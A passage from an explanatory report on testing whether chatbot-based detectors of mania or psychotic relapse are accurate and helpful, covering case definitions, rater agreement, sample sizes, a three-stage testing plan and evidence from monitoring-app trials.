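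Correcting the flag also requires correcting any copies of it. One CONNECT participant would agree to monitoring only if mistaken predictions did not stay on their record. Another was uneasy about private companies making these decisions and wanted an outside body to oversee them. Such a body could hear appeals that the company had rejected.

Some CONNECT participants feared that reading about a possible relapse could help bring one on, while others would welcome the warning. A company could let users choose whether to be told about a flag immediately, to be told through someone they trust, or to check a page when they want. In each case, the wording should describe what the system noticed and leave open whether the user is ill.

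## Testing whether detection works and helps

A company has to test both whether a detector's flags are right and whether acting on them improves people's health, because an accurate detector could still help nobody. Accuracy is hard to measure because clinicians often disagree about who is ill. Most randomised trials of monitoring apps have found little or no health benefit, though a small trial published in June 2026 found a large one.

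### What counts as a case

Researchers don't all agree on how to define psychotic relapse. According to *The ILIA study*, it usually means a psychiatric hospital stay or a measurable worsening of symptoms. In the studies that Ghelfi and colleagues reviewed, definitions ranged from a change in a rating-scale score to an admission or a change of medication. Each definition misses some people and wrongly includes others. Counting admissions misses someone whose family looks after her at home during an episode, and counting medication changes can include people whose doctor changed a drug only because of its side effects.

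The definition can greatly change how accurate a detector seems. At least 18 of the 45 false alarms from Birnbaum and colleagues' Facebook model coincided with psychotic symptoms, and in six of those cases the patient was known not to be taking medication as prescribed. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that such models may therefore be better than they look.

If those 18 months counted as cases, 53 of the model's 80 flags would be correct, raising its precision from 44% to 66%. But nobody checked the 27 healthy months that the model didn't flag. If 11 of them also involved symptoms, about the same share as the 18 in 45, then 64% of all the months in the test would be cases, and a precision of 66% would be hardly better than chance. The broader definition would have raised precision mainly by making cases more common.

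Clinicians also disagree when they judge text. Those who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, and some of that agreement was luck. If each clinician approved half of the replies at random, any two would agree 50% of the time. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

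With 74% agreement, kappa would be (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.48. Raters of the Human Line Project's harm reports agreed about as well on which reports described delusions, with a kappa of 0.52.

### How wrong labels distort accuracy

Mistakes in diagnosis can make a good detector look poor. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are manic, and a detector flags exactly those 100. The psychiatrists checking the detector recognise mania in 90 of the 100 and wrongly diagnose it in 45 of the other 900. They therefore record 135 cases, of which the detector flagged 90, so its measured sensitivity is 67% instead of 100%.

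The problem is worse when cases are rare. If 700 people in a million are ill and psychiatrists wrongly diagnose one well person in 1,000, they add 999 false cases to the 700 real ones. A perfect detector would flag only the 700, so it would appear to miss 59% of cases.

Wrong labels can also make a detector look more accurate than it is, if the clinicians make the same mistakes as the detector. A psychiatrist who reads only a chat log might also take a novelist's notes for delusions, and the false alarm would then count as a correct flag. The diagnosis should therefore come from an interview by someone who has seen neither the flags nor the chats.

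BipoSense, a German study of bipolar disorder, shows how much work this takes. *Investigating behavioral inertia in passively sensed smartphone parameters* describes how experts interviewed each patient 26 times in a year, using standard diagnostic criteria to assess the previous 14 days. Ludwig and colleagues interviewed their 29 patients equally often, for a total of about 750 interviews and 20 manic or hypomanic episodes.

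Researchers also need to agree on how to report results. *Performance of active and passive ambulatory assessment measures and mood monitoring*, a review of 42 bipolar studies, counted 487 different smartphone-based performance metrics and could not combine them. It found that current evidence does not establish passively collected data as a valid and reliable measure of mood.

### Three stages of testing

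A company could test a detector in three stages, each riskier for users than the last. There appear to be no agreed pass marks, so those in the table are suggestions. They are meant for detectors whose users have bipolar disorder and have opted in.

| Stage | What happens | Pass mark | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked histories | Patients donate old chats, which researchers compare with clinical records | Sensitivity clearly above 60%, with a specificity of at least 90% | Timing and language drift add nothing to a model that reads content alone |
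| Silent run | The detector scores new chats, but its flags change nothing | At least a third of flags correct over three months | Fewer than a fifth of flags are correct, or well users in one group get twice as many flags as others |
| Randomised rollout | Flags change what the chatbot does for half of the volunteers | Fewer days ill than with safe replies alone | Hospital stays or suicide attempts are clearly more common among people who get the responses |

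About 12% of people with bipolar disorder are in a manic, hypomanic or mixed state in a given week. At that base rate, a detector that barely passed the first stage would be right about 45% of the time when it flagged someone. The pass mark for the silent run is lower because accuracy usually falls on new data.

In the first stage, researchers should test the model on people and periods it was not trained on, to avoid leakage. To measure false alarms, they also need chats from people who stayed well, including some who work nights, write fiction or use a chatbot for most of the day.

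Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to attempt this first stage by studying patients' chat logs. If they find markers that predict a crisis, companies could use those markers to restrict access to a chatbot or, for children, to alert parents, according to López González. "We need data to establish those decision points," says Karthik Sarma, one of the researchers.

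The UCSF study could show whether patients' chats change before a crisis. But treatment records often show when someone got help rather than when the episode began, so a marker that appeared a week before admission might have appeared after the first symptoms. And because the study's participants have mental illness, it can't measure how many healthy users would show the same markers.

A silent run tests the detector on live chats without letting its flags influence anyone. Otherwise, a correct flag would look like a false alarm if the response to it prevented an episode.

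During the silent run, the company may flag a user as probably manic and do nothing, which is ethically difficult. Volunteers would have to agree to this in advance, and the chatbot should still respond to suicidal statements as usual. If the flags proved very accurate, the company should end the silent run early and start the trial.

In the randomised rollout, the detector should run for everyone, with responses to its flags switched off in one group. Researchers can then compare flagged people who got a response with flagged people who did not. Both groups should get the company's best safe replies. Otherwise, any benefit might come from a better chatbot rather than from detection.

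### How many people a test needs

Suppose researchers expect a sensitivity (*Se*) of 0.77 and want to estimate it to within 5 percentage points (*d* = 0.05). For a 95% confidence interval, the number of confirmed cases they need is:

*n* = 1.96² × *Se* × (1 − *Se*) / *d*² = 3.84 × 0.77 × 0.23 / 0.0025 ≈ 272

The study by Lim and colleagues had only 21 manic episodes. With that few cases, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 59% to 95%.

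If 0.07% of users are ill in a given week, a study would need about 390,000 users to include 272 cases, and researchers would have to confirm every case among them. Interviewing only the people the detector flags would show how many flags are correct, but not how many cases it misses. In the earlier example of a million users, the detector missed 161 cases among the roughly 880,000 people it did not flag. Researchers would have to interview around 5,500 of those people to find one missed case.

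A test among people with bipolar disorder is much more practical. If 12% are manic, hypomanic or in a mixed state in a given week, a sample of about 2,300 people would include 272 such cases. Among the people the detector didn't flag, about 1 in 29 would be a missed case. Testing whether a detector can warn of an episode before it starts takes longer. In the Japanese records that Tokumitsu and colleagues studied, 19% of patients who began the year in remission had a manic or hypomanic episode during it. At that rate, researchers would need to follow about 1,400 people for a year.

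The randomised rollout would need even more people, about 900 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly risk of an episode from 20% to 15%. A trial looking at first episodes of psychosis in the general public would need about 350,000 users per group to detect a fall of one-fifth, even if 100 in 100,000 people developed psychosis each year, which is the top of the usual range. A large chatbot company has that many users, but it would need their consent and access to their medical records.

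### Whether monitoring helps people with bipolar disorder

No trial appears to have tested alerts based on chatbot use. The closest evidence comes from monitoring apps for patients. In two Danish trials, MONARCA I and MONARCA II, patients rated their mood, sleep and other symptoms every day on a phone. A nurse reviewed the data and contacted anyone who seemed to be getting worse. *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions* is the protocol for RADMIS, which tested a similar system, with added exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in people who had just left hospital.

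*Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, 2026) reviewed these three trials and two others. One tested LiveWell, an American self-management app with daily and weekly check-ins, and the other tested MoodSwings, a website with mood tracking and advice on preventing relapse. The table also includes two trials from 2026.

| Trial | Patients | Length | Compared with | Result |
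|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 67 | 6 months | Normal phone use | No clear overall benefit |
| MONARCA II | 129 | 9 months | Normal phone use | No improvement in mania or depression |
| RADMIS | 98 | 6 months | Usual care | No reduction in readmissions |
| LiveWell | 205 | 4 months of check-ins | Usual care | No overall fall in relapse; a lower risk in low-risk patients |
| MoodSwings | 304 | 12 months | Online discussion forum | Fewer depressive symptoms |
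| SmartBipolar | 201 | 6 months | Monitoring without clinical feedback | No difference |
| Circadian Rhythm for Mood | 93 | 12 months | Sham app | 15 episodes against 53 |

Faurholt-Jepsen, Vinberg and colleagues (2014), in *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity*, describe fewer manic symptoms but more sustained depressive ones in the monitored group of MONARCA I, so monitoring may have affected the two in opposite ways. Astill Wright reports a statistically non-significant trend towards worse depression in both MONARCA trials. Perhaps a daily question about mood reminds some people how bad they feel.

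Across six comparisons, Astill Wright found that monitoring reduced manic symptoms by 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.34 to an increase of 0.01. (The abstract omits the minus sign, so the reduction looks like an increase.) The paper describes this as no effect, but the data are also compatible with a modest benefit. None of the trials compared basic monitoring alone with no monitoring, because every app added something else, such as a nurse, coaching or a relapse plan.

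A second meta-analysis from January 2026, *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health*, is more positive. Machleid, Michnevich and colleagues pooled nine randomised trials in people with various diagnoses and found small improvements in symptoms, with notable effects on mania. They judged the trials to have a moderate risk of bias and called the evidence of clinical benefit limited.

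SmartBipolar, published in March 2026, came closer to isolating the effect of a clinician's response. In *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback*, Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues assigned patients to daily monitoring with CBT exercises and clinical feedback, monitoring with the exercises but no feedback, or monitoring alone. They found no difference between the groups in mood instability or any other outcome patients reported. Because all three groups monitored their mood, the trial can't show whether monitoring is better than nothing. It suggests that sending the data to a clinician adds little, at least for people who have had the illness for years.

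The clearest positive result comes from the Circadian Rhythm for Mood (CRM) app, tested in South Korea. The app collected data on sleep, activity and heart rate from a Fitbit and on light from a phone. It gave users a three-day mood forecast, alerts when their daily rhythm became less stable, and daily advice on when to seek bright light. A comparison group used a sham app that looked identical but gave advice that was not tailored to their data. According to The Mental Elf's *Can a circadian rhythm app stop depression and bipolar relapse?*, the 38 people analysed in the CRM group had 15 mood episodes in a year, compared with 53 among the 42 in the sham group.

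This is a very large effect. Nine people dropped out of the CRM group before giving any follow-up data, compared with four in the sham group. As a harsh test of the result, the researchers assumed that the nine had relapsed as often as people using the sham app and that the four had not relapsed at all. The sham group's rate of episodes was still 1.75 times the CRM group's.

The trial provides little evidence about mania, though. Psychiatric News' *Stabilizing Circadian Rhythms Reduces Recurrence of Mood Episodes* reports only four manic episodes, two in each group. Most of the other episodes were depressive, and some participants had major depression rather than bipolar disorder. The benefit may also have come from the advice about light, which could help even if the forecasts were inaccurate. The senior researcher co-founded the company behind the app, so a trial by an independent team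 would be especially valuable.

According to *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, remote monitoring has not yet significantly improved outcomes. That is true of the Danish trials, but the CRM result is a clear exception for mood episodes in general. No single trial has shown a convincing benefit for mania.

### Whether monitoring helps people with psychosis

An early Czech programme called ITAREPS used text messages to monitor patients for early signs of relapse so that doctors could increase their medication. *The Information Technology Aided Relapse Prevention Programme in Schizophrenia* (Španiel, Vohlídka and colleagues, 2008) followed 73 patients, with help from 56 relatives, and reported a 77% fall in hospital stays. But the study compared patients with their own past, not with a control group. People often join such a programme after a bad period, so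 their admissions might have fallen anyway.

In EMPOWER, a trial in Scotland and Australia, patients answered daily questions about their wellbeing on a phone and had support from peer workers. If their answers suggested a possible relapse, an algorithm prompted a check-in, and clinicians decided whether to do more. HealthDay's *Tech With Peer Support, Clinical Triage Feasible for Psychosis* (2022) reports that the programme was feasible and that its users were less afraid of relapse. This feasibility trial, with 73 people, was too small to support the article's claim that such technology "can detect and prevent relapse". ILIA, a larger randomised trial of relapse monitoring, has published its protocol.

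All of these trials had staff who could contact patients, and several had doctors who could change the treatment. A chatbot company usually has neither, so a positive result from one of these trials would be weak evidence that a chatbot's flags help, and a negative result would not prove the flags useless.

### Harms to measure

Trials of monitoring have seldom looked closely for harm. Machleid and colleagues found that studies rarely reported adverse effects, though some mentioned psychological distress. In one Danish trial of people with depression, three participants found the monitoring stressful. Astill Wright suggests that monitoring may be especially risky for people with paranoia and people whose partners have used monitoring to control them. A chatbot trial should ask flagged users how the response made them feel, and analyse false flags separately.

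Some users will leave, which is itself a harm and can distort the results. If people who are becoming manic close their accounts because the chatbot keeps asking about sleep, the remaining users will look healthier. In RADMIS, 53% of the control group dropped out, compared with 22% of the monitored group, which makes the comparison less reliable. Researchers should therefore keep following people who leave, through interviews or medical records.

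Lost trust is harder to see, because someone who no longer trusts the chatbot may keep using it but stop mentioning their illness. Researchers could ask both groups whether they have held anything back. They should also ask whether users rely on the detector too much. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, participants warned that missed relapses could create "a false sense of security" and lead people to delay seeking help.

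Staff may stop taking alerts seriously if most are false, a problem called alert fatigue. At the accuracy reported in the psychosis studies, about 1 flag in 220 would be correct if a company screened every user. A reviewer who checked 50 flags a day would see a real case about once every four or five working days. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest adjusting thresholds to each person's baseline to reduce false alarms. A company could also add known cases to the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are, then measure how many the reviewers catch.

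A detector that passes all three stages can still become less accurate later. A new model might write longer replies, which would make sessions longer, or stop encouraging grand theories, which would change what manic users write. Users' habits also change, such as when they start using a chatbot at work. If specificity fell from 99% to 98%, false alarms would double, although overall accuracy would hardly change.

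The company should therefore repeat a short silent run before each major model update and interview a random sample of flagged and unflagged volunteers every few months. If the share of users flagged suddenly rose by a fifth, the company could go back to giving everyone the same safe replies until it found out why.
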